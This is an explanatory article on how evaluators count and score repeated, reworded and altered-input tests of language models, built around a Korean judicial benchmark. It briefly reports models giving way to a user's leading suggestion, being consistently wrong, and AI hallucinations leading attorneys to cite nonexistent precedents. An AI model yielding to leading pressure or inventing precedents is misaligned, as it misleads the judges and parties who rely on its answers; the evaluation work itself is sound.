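# Measuring language-model risk with single, input-variant, prompt-variant and repeat tests

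## What is being tested, and the four ways of testing it

Evaluators measure how often a language model fails by giving it questions with known answers and counting the wrong replies. The count depends partly on whether they ask each question once, change a fact in the material, change the wording of the request, or send the identical request several times. Each procedure measures a different aspect of the model's behavior, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

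*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of judicial work from Seoul National University and the Korean company KT, pairs an October 2002 Supreme Court of Korea decision on a mortgage contract with candidate summaries that a model must accept or reject. The plaintiff had had a low IQ since childhood and had lived with the family's help, without regular schooling. The Court held the contract void because the plaintiff lacked the capacity to decide, rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, wrongly accepted a summary that gets the outcome right but leaves out the Court's rebuttal of the lower court and the evidence on capacity.

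Under the *single protocol*, the evaluator puts each candidate summary to the model once to learn how often the model errs on this kind of material. Under the *input-variant protocol*, the evaluator asks the same question after changing a detail of the source text. For example, the evaluator might rewrite a court decision on whether a contract is void so that the plaintiff is a woman. The plaintiff's sex has no bearing on whether the contract is void, so if the answer changes, the evaluator has a reason to suspect bias. Under the *prompt-variant protocol*, the evaluator keeps the decision the same but changes the request, for example by first suggesting that the lower court's ruling was more persuasive. This tests how much a user's phrasing can affect the model's answer. Under the *repeat protocol*, the evaluator sends the original prompt five times, unchanged, to see whether the answer stays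 the same.

### Terms

A *source item* is one written test case consisting of a source text, a question about it and one or more candidate statements. A *target* is one candidate statement with its correct yes/no label. A *judgment* is one scored answer to one target under one variant or repetition. A target therefore yields one judgment under the single protocol and five when the model gets the same prompt five times.

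"Protocol" often has a wider meaning. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network on AI measurement whose members include South Korea, Britain and the United States, uses the word for everything an evaluator does, from choosing items and formatting prompts to querying the model and scoring its outputs. The four protocols above differ only in what changes from one request to the next.

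A test that collects several judgments per target needs a way to combine them. The *strict score* is the share of targets that the model answers correctly on every variant or repetition, and the *mean score* is the share of all judgments that are correct. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of pairs of answers to the same target that match, whether or not they are correct. A *flip* is a change in the model's answer to a target between two variants or repetitions. A *stable error* is a target that the model gets wrong in the same way every time.

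A model can have many stable errors and no flips. A.X-3.1-Light, one of the Korean models in *TriBench-Ko*, answered yes to almost everything. Its pairwise agreement rounds to 100%, which would rank it first on consistency alone, but it was wrong every time on 47% of the targets with several judgments.

*Test–retest disagreement* is the share of targets whose outcome changes when the evaluator reruns an unchanged setup. It also matters for the variant protocols, because some of the flips they record would have happened without any change to the facts or the wording.

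### Risk

Risk here means the chance that a model gives a wrong or harmful answer in use, together with the kind of harm involved. The EU's AI Act defines risk similarly, as the probability of harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). A benchmark gives evidence only about the probability, and that evidence is partial because the benchmark's mix of cases may not match the mix in a working court. Severity depends on what people do with the answer. A bad summary does little harm if the judge rereads the decision, but could do a great deal if the judge relies on the summary instead.

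AI is already used in Korean legal work, and it has caused harm. Lee (2026), in *AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms*, reported that attorneys had cited nonexistent precedents in submissions because of AI hallucinations, and that the National Court Administration was considering fines and other measures. According to The Korea Times, the administration has also built and piloted its own AI platform for legal research and trial management. *TriBench-Ko* uses "risk" a little more loosely, to mean a type of failure such as omission or bias.

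### What makes an answer vary

Six things can change the result that an evaluator records:

- the item, since some cases are harder than others
- the details inside the item, such as a party's sex
- the wording of the request
- sampling, the random element in how a model picks its words
- the hardware and software that serve the model
- the *judge model*, if the evaluator uses a second language model to label the first one's answers

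A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picks one, a step called *sampling*. *Temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model takes the most likely token. Outputs often vary even at zero, because *nondeterminism*, meaning different outputs from the same model for the same prompt and settings, can also come from the serving system. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues that infrastructure alone produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine percentage points at temperature zero. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, warn that a system may split a request into separately processed parts under heavy load, so an evaluator who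 tests only at quiet times misses the effect.

Temperature zero also hides uncertainty, as Messing points out. A model that assigns 51% probability to yes will output yes every time, just like a model that assigns 99%. Five identical answers at temperature zero are therefore weak evidence that the model assigns a high probability to that answer.

A *variance component* is the part of the spread in scores that comes from one source, such as items, prompts or repetitions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example of why it is useful to separate them. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. Results on the table task varied less within each question and more between questions than results on the logic task. A user who asks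 the same question twice is therefore more likely to get different results on the logic task, even though the averages are about the same.

The sizes of the variance components depend heavily on the setup, so an evaluator can't assume that shares measured on one benchmark hold for another. On the AILuminate safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the main effect of prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between items within the same category accounted for 72.2%.

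### Where the tests come from

The input-variant protocol comes from software testing. Engineers often can't say what the correct output of a complex program is, but they can say how it should respond to a known change in the input. A check of this kind is called a metamorphic test. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language processing with a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping one place name for another in an airline review. Its directional tests make a change with a known effect. For example, adding an insult to a tweet should not make the program rate it as more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model of the time failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations. Neither type of test needs an answer key, so they take less work to create, but a model that gives the same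 wrong answer before and after the swap passes an invariance test. *TriBench-Ko* also tests for invariance but uses an answer key, so a stable error counts as a failure.

Work on prompt wording followed in 2023 and 2024. Benchmarks then typically used one instruction per task. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how much that choice mattered by running 20 models on 39 tasks with thousands of paraphrased instructions, about 6.5 million instances in total. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one model, Flan-T5-large, by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model in the same family by 46%. Rankings also changed, with one model coming first under one wording and ninth under another. *State of What Art?* recommends that evaluators test several prompts and choose how to combine the results according to what they want to know. *Prompt-agnostic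 Language Models* (2026) describes FormatSpread, a method from the same period that tested formatting choices that don't affect meaning, such as separators, capitals and spacing.

Those models are long outdated, and researchers disagree about how much of the problem came from the models themselves. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers wrong when they came in an unexpected form. On one science benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy across 12 prompt templates had a standard deviation of 0.28 under automatic scoring and 0.005 when a judge model read the answers. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, still find sensitivity in much stronger models, though the amount depends on how the prompt is changed. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points under the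 worst word-level noise, such as typos, but only 0.4 under the worst paraphrase. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points to paraphrase. The two studies partly agree, since most of the models in *Brittlebench* also coped well with paraphrase, but GPT-5's loss is evidence that scoring was not the whole problem.

Researchers now draw similar distinctions for AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency across runs separately from robustness to changed conditions. It found that across 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

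### The design of TriBench-Ko

*TriBench-Ko* combines the four protocols in one benchmark, which covers four tasks from a judge's daily work. The model checks a summary against the full decision (summarization), judges which retrieved cases are relevant (precedent retrieval), identifies the questions the court has to settle (legal issue extraction), and determines what each piece of evidence in a complaint is meant to prove (evidence analysis).

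The benchmark pairs these tasks with eight risks, each of which has one protocol. It covers 31 of the 32 possible task–risk pairs, leaving out statutory misapplication in precedent retrieval, where the model only matches cases and applies no statute.

| Risk | What the test looks for | Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Accepting invented facts, cases or statutes | Single |
| Omission | Accepting a text that lacks legally essential content | Single |
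| Statutory misapplication | Accepting a provision that does not fit the facts | Single |
| Adjudicative overreach | Accepting language that decides the case in the judge's place | Single |
| Demographic bias | Errors when only a protected attribute differs | Input-variant |
| Overcompliance | Giving way to a user's leading suggestion | Prompt-variant |
| Prompt sensitivity | Errors that depend on how the user phrases the request | Prompt-variant |
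| Nondeterminism | Errors that come and go under an identical prompt | Repeat |

The paper is inconsistent about how it tests prompt sensitivity. Its overview table lists the repeat protocol, but its detailed tables list prompt variants. The number of judgments fits two wordings per target, not five repetitions, so the overview table is probably wrong.

Two features of this design limit what the scores show. The model always judges a statement that someone else wrote, so "hallucination" here means failing to notice an invented precedent, and a model that spots one reliably might still invent its own when drafting. Because each risk has its own items, the benchmark also does not run all four protocols on the same items. If a model scores higher under the repeat protocol than under the prompt-variant protocol, the changes in wording may have lowered the prompt-variant score, or the prompt-variant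 questions may have been harder.

The creators randomly sampled cases from a reference collection that Korean law schools publish for the bar examination. One annotator drafted the items, and a former Korean judge checked that the instructions resembled what judges write. Three attorneys independently reviewed the texts and their labels. They settled disagreements with the annotator and dropped any item they couldn't agree on.

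All models ran at temperature zero with a limit of 64 output tokens and a standing instruction to answer only with the Korean word for yes or no, though some questions ask for "True" or "False". A simple parser accepts either form, takes the first marker it recognizes and gives no credit to a reply without one. Using a parser removes the judge model as a source of variation, but it also scores a badly formatted reply the same as a legal mistake. Hua and colleagues describe this kind of scoring problem, though one-word answers leave less room for it.

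Of the 13 models, three are from OpenAI, four were built with Korean in mind, and six are other open-weight models, most of them small. The newest is gpt-5.4, which also had the highest overall score.

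## How one source item becomes many judgments

*TriBench-Ko* has 265 source items, 1,414 targets and 2,663 judgments per model, and any of these numbers could be taken as the benchmark's size. The word "item" is also ambiguous. The main text of *TriBench-Ko* counts 1,414 "binary items", but its appendix defines an item as a source text with a question and all its candidate statements, which would give 265 items. NAAIMES defines a test item as an individual question or problem, which could fit either usage.

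The number of judgments comes from a multiplication:

judgments = source items × targets per item × variants × repetitions

A factor equals 1 when the evaluator doesn't vary that part of the test. Testing several temperatures multiplies the total by the number of temperatures, and testing several models multiplies it again by the number of models. If two judge models label every answer, the evaluator has twice as many labels to analyze but the same number of answers from the tested model.

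The formula applies when every source item has the same number of targets and every target has the same number of variants and repetitions. Otherwise, the evaluator has to multiply variants by repetitions for each target and add up the results.

### One item under each protocol

Suppose the court decision on the mortgage contract comes with five candidate summaries. *TriBench-Ko* gives the model one candidate at a time, each with the source text and the question. Under the single protocol, the model therefore gets five requests and returns five judgments.

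In the input-variant protocol, the evaluator adds a version of the decision in which the plaintiff is a woman. The model judges the five summaries against both versions, for a total of 10 judgments. The prompt-variant protocol also yields 10, because the model judges each summary once after a neutral question and once after a question that favors the lower court. In the repeat protocol, the evaluator sends each of the five original prompts five times and collects 25 judgments.

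An evaluator could also combine the protocols on the same item, and the cost depends on how:

| Design for one item with five summaries | Requests per summary | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 1 | 5 |
| Input-variant, two versions of the decision | 2 | 10 |
| Prompt-variant, two wordings | 2 | 10 |
| Repeat, five times | 5 | 25 |
| All four, run separately | 10 | 50 |
| All four, sharing the answers to the original prompt | 7 | 35 |
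| Every version with every wording, five times each | 20 | 100 |

Running the four protocols separately wastes calls because it sends the original prompt eight times per summary. The evaluator can instead send it five times and use one of those answers as both the single-protocol result and the baseline for the two variants. The last design needs almost three times as many model calls as this shared design, but only it can show whether the leading question does more damage when the plaintiff is a woman.

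### The counts in TriBench-Ko

The same arithmetic reproduces most of the published totals. The table below takes its source items and judgments from the paper's results and its targets from the paper's overview of tasks and risks, with one correction to the hallucination count.

| Risk | Source items | Targets | Judgments per target | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 36 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
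| Omission | 36 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Statutory misapplication | 26 | 130 | 1 | 130 |
| Adjudicative overreach | 35 | 175 | 1 | 175 |
| Demographic bias | 28 | 177 | 2 | 329 (expected: 354) |
| Overcompliance | 35 | 227 | 2 | 454 |
| Prompt sensitivity | 34 | 170 | 2 | 340 |
| Nondeterminism | 35 | 175 | 5 | 875 |
| Total | 265 | 1,414 | | 2,663 |

With 13 models, the whole study comes to 34,619 judgments.

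Nondeterminism has about an eighth of the targets but a third of the judgments. It has the same number of targets as adjudicative overreach, so its larger number of judgments comes entirely from asking each question five times. Each group of five answers comes from one prompt, so the 875 judgments are not independent observations.

Most source items contain five statements. The exceptions are the precedent-retrieval items for demographic bias (72 statements across 7 items) and overcompliance (102 across 10), which average just over ten each. The other precedent-retrieval items average five, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Assuming five statements per item throughout would give 140 targets for demographic bias instead of 177, and 175 for overcompliance instead of 227.

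Most combinations of task and risk have exactly ten or five source items because the creators spread each combination over ten areas of law, or five for some tasks. Each combination therefore has roughly one source item per area of law. A claim about how well a model spots omissions in summaries of labor-law decisions would rest on about one court decision and five statements, which is far too little evidence.

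The material is less varied than even the figure of 265 suggests, because a single decision can appear in at least three source items. The paper's examples of hallucination, omission and adjudicative overreach failures all come from the October 2002 decision on the mortgage contract. The paper doesn't report how many different decisions the benchmark contains. A decision that is unusually hard to follow could lower the scores for several risks at once.

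### Where the published counts disagree

Recounting exposes several slips in the paper. The explanations below are inferences from its printed tables, not corrections by its creators.

The clearest inconsistency is in the demographic-bias count. Two versions of each source text for 177 targets should give 354 judgments per model, but the paper reports 329, an odd number that can't come from pairs alone. The shortfall of 25 equals the number of evidence-analysis targets for this risk. If the evaluators ran those 25 targets once and the other 152 twice, the total would be 25 + 304 = 329. Unreadable replies are a less likely cause because they get no credit in the benchmark but there is no description of removing them, and the paper reports one count for all 13 models. According to the appendix, every input-variant item has exactly two variants, so either that statement or the count is probably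 wrong. The released data label each version of a decision as original or synthetic, so counting the rows under each label would settle the question.

The target counts in the overview table don't add up either. They sum to 1,419, not the stated 1,414. The table gives 55 hallucination targets for legal issue extraction, but the appendix lists only 10 source items, which make 50 targets at five statements each. Changing that cell to 50 gives the stated total and also matches the 180 judgments for hallucination, so this correction is fairly safe.

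The "Repeat" label on prompt sensitivity is probably another mistake, since five repetitions of 170 targets would give 850 judgments instead of 340.

Readers can sometimes infer the number of targets from a score. Under the repeat protocol, gpt-5.4 has a strict score of 0.912. With 175 targets, 159 correct answers would give 0.909 and 160 would give 0.914, so the published score is impossible, but 155 correct out of 170 does give 0.912. The same check points to 172 targets instead of 177 for the input-variant protocol, and 387 instead of 397 for the prompt-variant protocol.

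A separate table on consistency supports these smaller numbers. They imply that gpt-5.4 got 139, 325 and 155 targets fully right under the three protocols, or 619 out of 729. That is 0.849, the share the paper reports for that model. The sums also match for the other five models that appear in both tables. The robustness analysis therefore seems to leave out 20 targets, equivalent to four source items with five statements each, and the paper doesn't mention leaving any out. The effect on the scores is probably small, but a reader who multiplies 0.912 by the full number of targets will get 159.6, which isn't a whole number.

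Overcompliance has 227 targets and two judgments per target, for a total of 454. The paper describes this test in two ways. In one passage, the model gets two separate requests, one neutral and one leading. In another, the model answers first and a simulated user then pushes back in the same conversation. Both designs produce 454 judgments, so the count can't confirm either description. The sample prompts show separate requests, which makes the first description more likely.

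### Crossing several factors

*TriBench-Ko* varies one thing at a time for each risk. In a *fully crossed* design, the evaluator runs every combination of the factors, so all of them multiply. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, used such a design to study how often models change their minds about refusing. The study put 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models at four temperatures, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random choices) at each temperature:

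876 requests × 4 temperatures × 5 seeds × 4 models = 70,080 responses

Each request is judged only on whether the model refuses, partly complies or complies, so the many judgments per request come from having each model answer it 20 times. Five of those answers are generated at temperature zero, where the model makes no random choices and changing the seed should have no effect. These 17,520 responses, a quarter of the data, amount to a repeat protocol with five repetitions.

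Crossing factors, or testing every combination of their values, quickly becomes impossible when there are many of them. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether legally irrelevant details change the prison sentences that models propose. They started from 1,100 Chinese court documents and 65 details, such as the defendant's sex or whether the trial was broadcast online. The details can take 161 values in total. Because the researchers changed one detail at a time, each document needed only 161 versions, which gives the 177,100 case descriptions in their dataset. Crossing all 65 details would require 2<sup>65</sup> versions of every document, or about 37 quintillion, even if each detail had only two values.

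Two of this dataset's counts are hard to reconcile with how Hu and colleagues describe building it. They say that they removed some crimes for certain details because those details can be legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is in a bribery case. But 177,100 is the full product, with nothing removed. They may have replaced the excluded documents, or the total may date from before the exclusions. They also describe taking 13 details from an earlier dataset and adding 51, which makes 64, not 65.

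### What to report so that others can recount

Readers can check a total only if they know the factors multiplied to get it. They also need the counts to judge how precise a score is. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which estimates how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, runs from 74% to 89%. A reader who sees only "83%" can't calculate that range, because it depends on the number of questions.

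ISED and NAAIMES both ask evaluators to document their data, settings and scoring. For a test with several judgments per target, a report should state:

- **Source items:** how many there are, how many different documents they come from, and what the evaluator did about near-duplicates. Larsen combined two collections of harmful requests and removed near-duplicates, which left 491 requests from one and 385 from the other.
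- **Targets:** the total, and the smallest and largest number per source item.
- **Variants:** how many versions of each target the model saw, including the original. "Two variants" in *TriBench-Ko* means the original and one changed version, but a reader could easily take it to mean three versions.
- **Repetitions and settings:** how many times each prompt went out, at which temperatures and with which seeds, and whether the evaluator ran every combination.
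- **Judge models:** which judge labeled which answers, with its version and prompt. In Larsen's study, one judge model labeled all four models' responses and another labeled those of two models. If both labeled every response from the models assigned to them, the study has 105,120 labels for 70,080 responses.
- **Exclusions:** what the evaluator left out and why. Larsen discloses that the study also generated responses from a fifth model but didn't use them in the results. NAAIMES recommends marking each log as a debugging, development or final run, and keeping the items used to refine prompts apart from those used for the reported score. Only the latter belong in the count.
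- **Scores:** the number of targets or judgments behind each one, and how several answers to a target became one result. Averaging the answers, taking a majority vote and accepting any one success measure different things, as NAAIMES points out.

Evaluators can report most of this in one sentence. For the nondeterminism test in *TriBench-Ko*, it could read, "We used 35 source items with five statements each, in one wording, and ran each statement five times at temperature zero, for 875 judgments per model." Evaluators can usually publish such a sentence even when they have to keep the questions private. ISED accepts that they may need to withhold the questions to prevent misuse or keep them out of training data, and recommends describing a sensitive dataset through metadata instead.

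## How grouped judgments become a score

Suppose a model judges one summary of the mortgage decision five times and gets it right four times. The strict score counts this target as a failure, and the mean score gives it 0.8. Pairwise agreement is 0.6, because five answers form ten pairs and the odd answer breaks four of them. The possible results for five yes/no answers are:

| Right answers out of five | Strict | Mean | Pairwise agreement | Group |
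|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Stable correct |
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Unstable |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Unstable |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Unstable |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Unstable |
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Stable error |

To score a whole test, the evaluator averages each column over all targets. Every target belongs to one of the three groups, so the groups' shares add up to 1. The strict score is the share of stable correct targets.

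Three groups are too few when a question has more than two possible answers, because a model can then be wrong every time and still change its answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, tested contract review with three labels: the contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. They counted a target as a stable error only if the model repeated the same wrong label, and they put targets with any invalid reply in a fourth group.

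### How the number of tries affects the score

Assume that a model answers a yes/no target correctly with probability p, and that its k tries are independent. The chance that it is right every time is p multiplied by itself k times. Two answers agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1−p)². For p = 0.9, the formulas give:

| Measure | Formula | k = 2 | k = 5 |
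|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | p<sup>k</sup> | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mean score | p | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise agreement | p² + (1−p)² | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Stable error | (1−p)<sup>k</sup> | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Unstable | 1 − p<sup>k</sup> − (1−p)<sup>k</sup> | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The same model would therefore have a strict score of 0.81 with two variants and 0.59 with five repetitions, so readers can't directly compare strict scores from the different protocols in *TriBench-Ko*. The mean score and pairwise agreement don't have this problem because their expected values are the same for any k.

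In practice, strict scores usually fall more slowly than p<sup>k</sup> because p varies between targets. If a model always gets the same half of the targets right and the other half wrong, its mean and strict scores are both 0.5, however many times the evaluator asks.

Researchers who study AI agents call the strict score *pass^k*. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench* as the chance that an agent succeeds on all k tries at a task, averaged over tasks. They contrasted it with the older *pass@k*, the chance of at least one success in k tries. Pass@k makes sense for writing code, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. A customer-service agent usually gets one chance with each customer, so Yao and colleagues wanted to measure whether it succeeds every time. In their retail tasks, gpt-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single try and about 25% of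 the time on all eight. If every task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2%, so the agent must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

The gap is still large for current agents. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 20 tries at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.70%, a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%. If a reader saw only one of its three scores, Qwen3.8-27B could seem mediocre, excellent or nearly useless, depending on the score.

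An evaluator who has run a task n times, with c successes, can estimate both measures for any k up to n:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. With four successes in five tries and k = 2, six of the ten pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

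Raising the observed success rate to the power k is a shortcut that gives 0.64 instead of 0.6. The error can be much larger when k is large. With k = 20, a task with 19 successes in 20 tries gets 0.36 from the shortcut but zero from the exact formula, because the agent failed once. Li and colleagues seem to have used the shortcut for pass^20, since no whole number of tasks out of 507 makes 10.93%. If so, Qwen3.8-27B completed fewer than 10.93% of the tasks 20 times out of 20.

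The exact formulas assume that the order of the tries doesn't matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier tries leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If an agent cancels a purchase on its first try, the evaluator has to restore it before the second. Yes/no questions about a court decision meet this condition more easily, as long as each request starts a new conversation.

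### Calculating flips from two averages

*TriBench-Ko* gives strict and mean scores for six models under each protocol with several judgments per target, but it doesn't give a separate flip rate for each protocol. When there are two variants, readers can calculate it. A target that the model gets right both times adds 1 to the mean before averaging, and a target that it gets right once adds one half. The mean score is therefore the strict score plus half the unstable share, which gives:

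unstable share = 2 × (mean − strict)

stable error = 1 + strict − 2 × mean

These identities don't require independent answers or equally difficult targets. Applied to the prompt-variant results, they give:

| Model | Strict | Mean | Unstable | Stable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.840 | 0.868 | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.749 | 0.797 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.729 | 0.783 | 10.8% | 16.3% |
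| kt-midm-2.0 | 0.711 | 0.716 | 1.0% | 27.9% |
| gpt-4o | 0.643 | 0.736 | 18.6% | 17.1% |
| phi-4 | 0.607 | 0.705 | 19.6% | 19.7% |

Rounding in the published scores could move each unstable share by up to 0.2 percentage points.

Changing the prompt changed gpt-4o's answer on 18.6% of targets, more than three times as often as gpt-5.4's. The ranking also depends on the choice of score, since gpt-4o has a higher mean score than kt-midm-2.0, KT's Korean model, but a lower strict score. A user who asks each question once, in either wording, would get more right answers from gpt-4o, but kt-midm-2.0 would be better for someone who needs answers that stay right under both wordings. Even so, more than a quarter of kt-midm-2.0's answers would be wrong under both.

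The identity doesn't work for five repetitions, because an unstable target could have anywhere from one to four right answers. For gpt-5.4, however, the published scores are enough to determine the result. Its strict score under the repeat protocol is 0.912, or 155 of the 170 targets that the scores imply. Its mean score of 0.921 means 783 right answers out of 850, eight more than those 155 targets account for. The pairwise agreement of 0.995 fits only if two targets each had one answer that differed from the other four. To account for the eight extra right answers, the model must have answered both targets correctly four times out of five. It got the remaining 13 targets wrong every time. About 1.2% of targets were therefore unstable and 7.6% were stable errors.

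We can also use these counts to compare protocols with the same number of tries. The pass^2 formula gives gpt-5.4 a strict score of about 0.919 with two repetitions instead of five. This is still well above its prompt-variant score of 0.840, so the number of tries doesn't explain the gap, though the difference in items might.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

*TriBench-Ko* also reports the three-way split for all 13 models, with the input-variant, prompt-variant and repeat protocols combined. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

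| Model | Stable correct | Stable error | Unstable | Unstable targets as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.849 | 0.096 | 0.055 | 36% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.778 | 0.139 | 0.084 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.765 | 0.163 | 0.071 | 30% |
| kt-midm-2.0 | 0.711 | 0.263 | 0.026 | 9% |
| gpt-4o | 0.691 | 0.171 | 0.137 | 44% |
| phi-4 | 0.676 | 0.199 | 0.125 | 39% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.665 | 0.251 | 0.084 | 25% |
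| gemma-3-12b | 0.617 | 0.295 | 0.088 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.295 | 0.091 | 24% |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 0.615 | 0.320 | 0.066 | 17% |
| kanana-1.5-8b | 0.553 | 0.336 | 0.111 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.422 | 0.067 | 14% |
| A.X-3.1-Light | 0.527 | 0.473 | 0.000 | 0% |

Since A.X-3.1-Light always answers yes, its stable correct share of 0.527 is just the share of targets whose right answer is yes.

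gpt-5.4 has more stable errors than unstable targets under the repeat, prompt-variant and input-variant protocols. Stable errors account for 13 of its 15 failures under the repeat protocol, and they outnumber unstable targets by 10.4% to 5.6% under the prompt-variant protocol and 10.4% to 8.8% under the input-variant protocol. These results don't support the paper's claim that gpt-5.4's remaining failures on prompt sensitivity and nondeterminism come mainly from variation in its output, unlike those of weaker models, which are consistently wrong. The prompt-variant figures include overcompliance, so they don't isolate prompt sensitivity, but the repeat figures cover nondeterminism alone. Instability does make up a larger share of gpt-5.4's failures than of Llama-3.1-8B's or A.X-3.1-Light's, but stable errors are more common than unstable targets for every model in the table.

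The agreement column in the same part of the paper lists 0.973 for gpt-5.4, but the model's pairwise agreement should be about 0.95, because almost all of its unstable targets have just two answers, which don't match. The published value fits a different measure, the share of answers that match the most common answer to the target. That measure counts two conflicting answers as 50% agreement instead of zero.

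*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) applied this most-common-answer measure to medical questions, asking each one in five styles. The two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model was the most consistent (0.845 to 0.888 across three datasets) but the least accurate (33.0% to 43.5%). On 77 of 200 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer all five times.

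Stronger models can also be consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected 12 answers to each of 30 contract questions, varying what else was in the request. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 questions but was wrong on six of those. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on only 25 and was wrong on one. With so few questions, the difference between the models is uncertain, but a ranking by consistency would put GPT-6 Astra first even though it was consistently wrong more often.

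Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right, at least on easy material. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), most models were more accurate on easy tasks when they behaved consistently, by as much as 16.5 percentage points. On hard tasks the relationship reversed for three of the four models, and automatic scoring marked 52 of 61 consistent results wrong. About 70% of the results marked wrong were real errors. Tasks counted as hard only if the models mostly failed them, which partly explains the high error rate but not the reversal.

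Stable errors limit what an evaluator or user can gain by asking again. *TriBench-Ko* suggests running weaker models several times to get more robust answers. If a model had an independent 90% chance of being right on every target, a majority vote over three answers would raise its accuracy to 97.2%. But Zhang and colleagues tried three-answer votes with four systems and found changes between −1.0 and +1.1 percentage points, none clearly different from zero. In their larger sample of 93 questions, between 42% and 74% of each system's failed answers came from targets where it gave the same wrong answer all 12 times, which voting cannot correct. Voting would do nothing for A.X-3.1-Light and probably little for Llama-3.1-8B.

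### Why the main table uses macro-F1

A model that always answers yes can have fairly high accuracy if yes is usually correct. The balance of labels varies across *TriBench-Ko*, so its main table reports *macro-F1*, which weights performance on both labels equally.

The calculation starts with precision and recall. For the label yes, precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of true yes targets that the model finds. F1 combines them:

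F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The evaluator calculates F1 separately for yes and no, then averages the two. A.X-3.1-Light has perfect recall on yes and a precision of about 0.527, so its F1 for yes is about 0.69. Its F1 for no is zero because it never correctly identifies a no case. The average is about 0.345, close to the 0.342 in the main table and far below the model's accuracy.

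Using macro-F1 instead of accuracy matters most when the labels are unbalanced. In the omission test for precedent retrieval, 76% of targets have the same label. A model that always chose that label would score 76% on accuracy but only 0.43 on macro-F1.

The overall score in the main table is the plain average of the eight risk scores, so nondeterminism, with 875 judgments, counts no more than statutory misapplication, with 130. However, the risk scores use individual judgments, so a target with one wrong answer out of five still gets credit for the other four. The paper calls the strict score its primary metric for variants and repetitions, but the main ranking doesn't use it.

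The same model and protocol can also get two different strict scores, depending on whether the calculation weights risks equally or pools all the targets. One table gives gpt-5.4 a prompt-variant score of 0.877, and another gives 0.840. The higher score is exactly the average of its scores on overcompliance (0.837) and prompt sensitivity (0.917). The lower score comes from pooling all the targets, which gives more weight to the large and difficult precedent-retrieval set for overcompliance. Both methods are legitimate, but a report needs to state which one it uses.

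### Choosing between strict, mean and worst-case scores

*TriBench-Ko* justifies strict scoring on the grounds that reliability matters in deployment. A court shouldn't use a tool whose answer depends on a party's sex or on how the clerk words the question, and correct answers in other cases don't help a party who received a wrong one.

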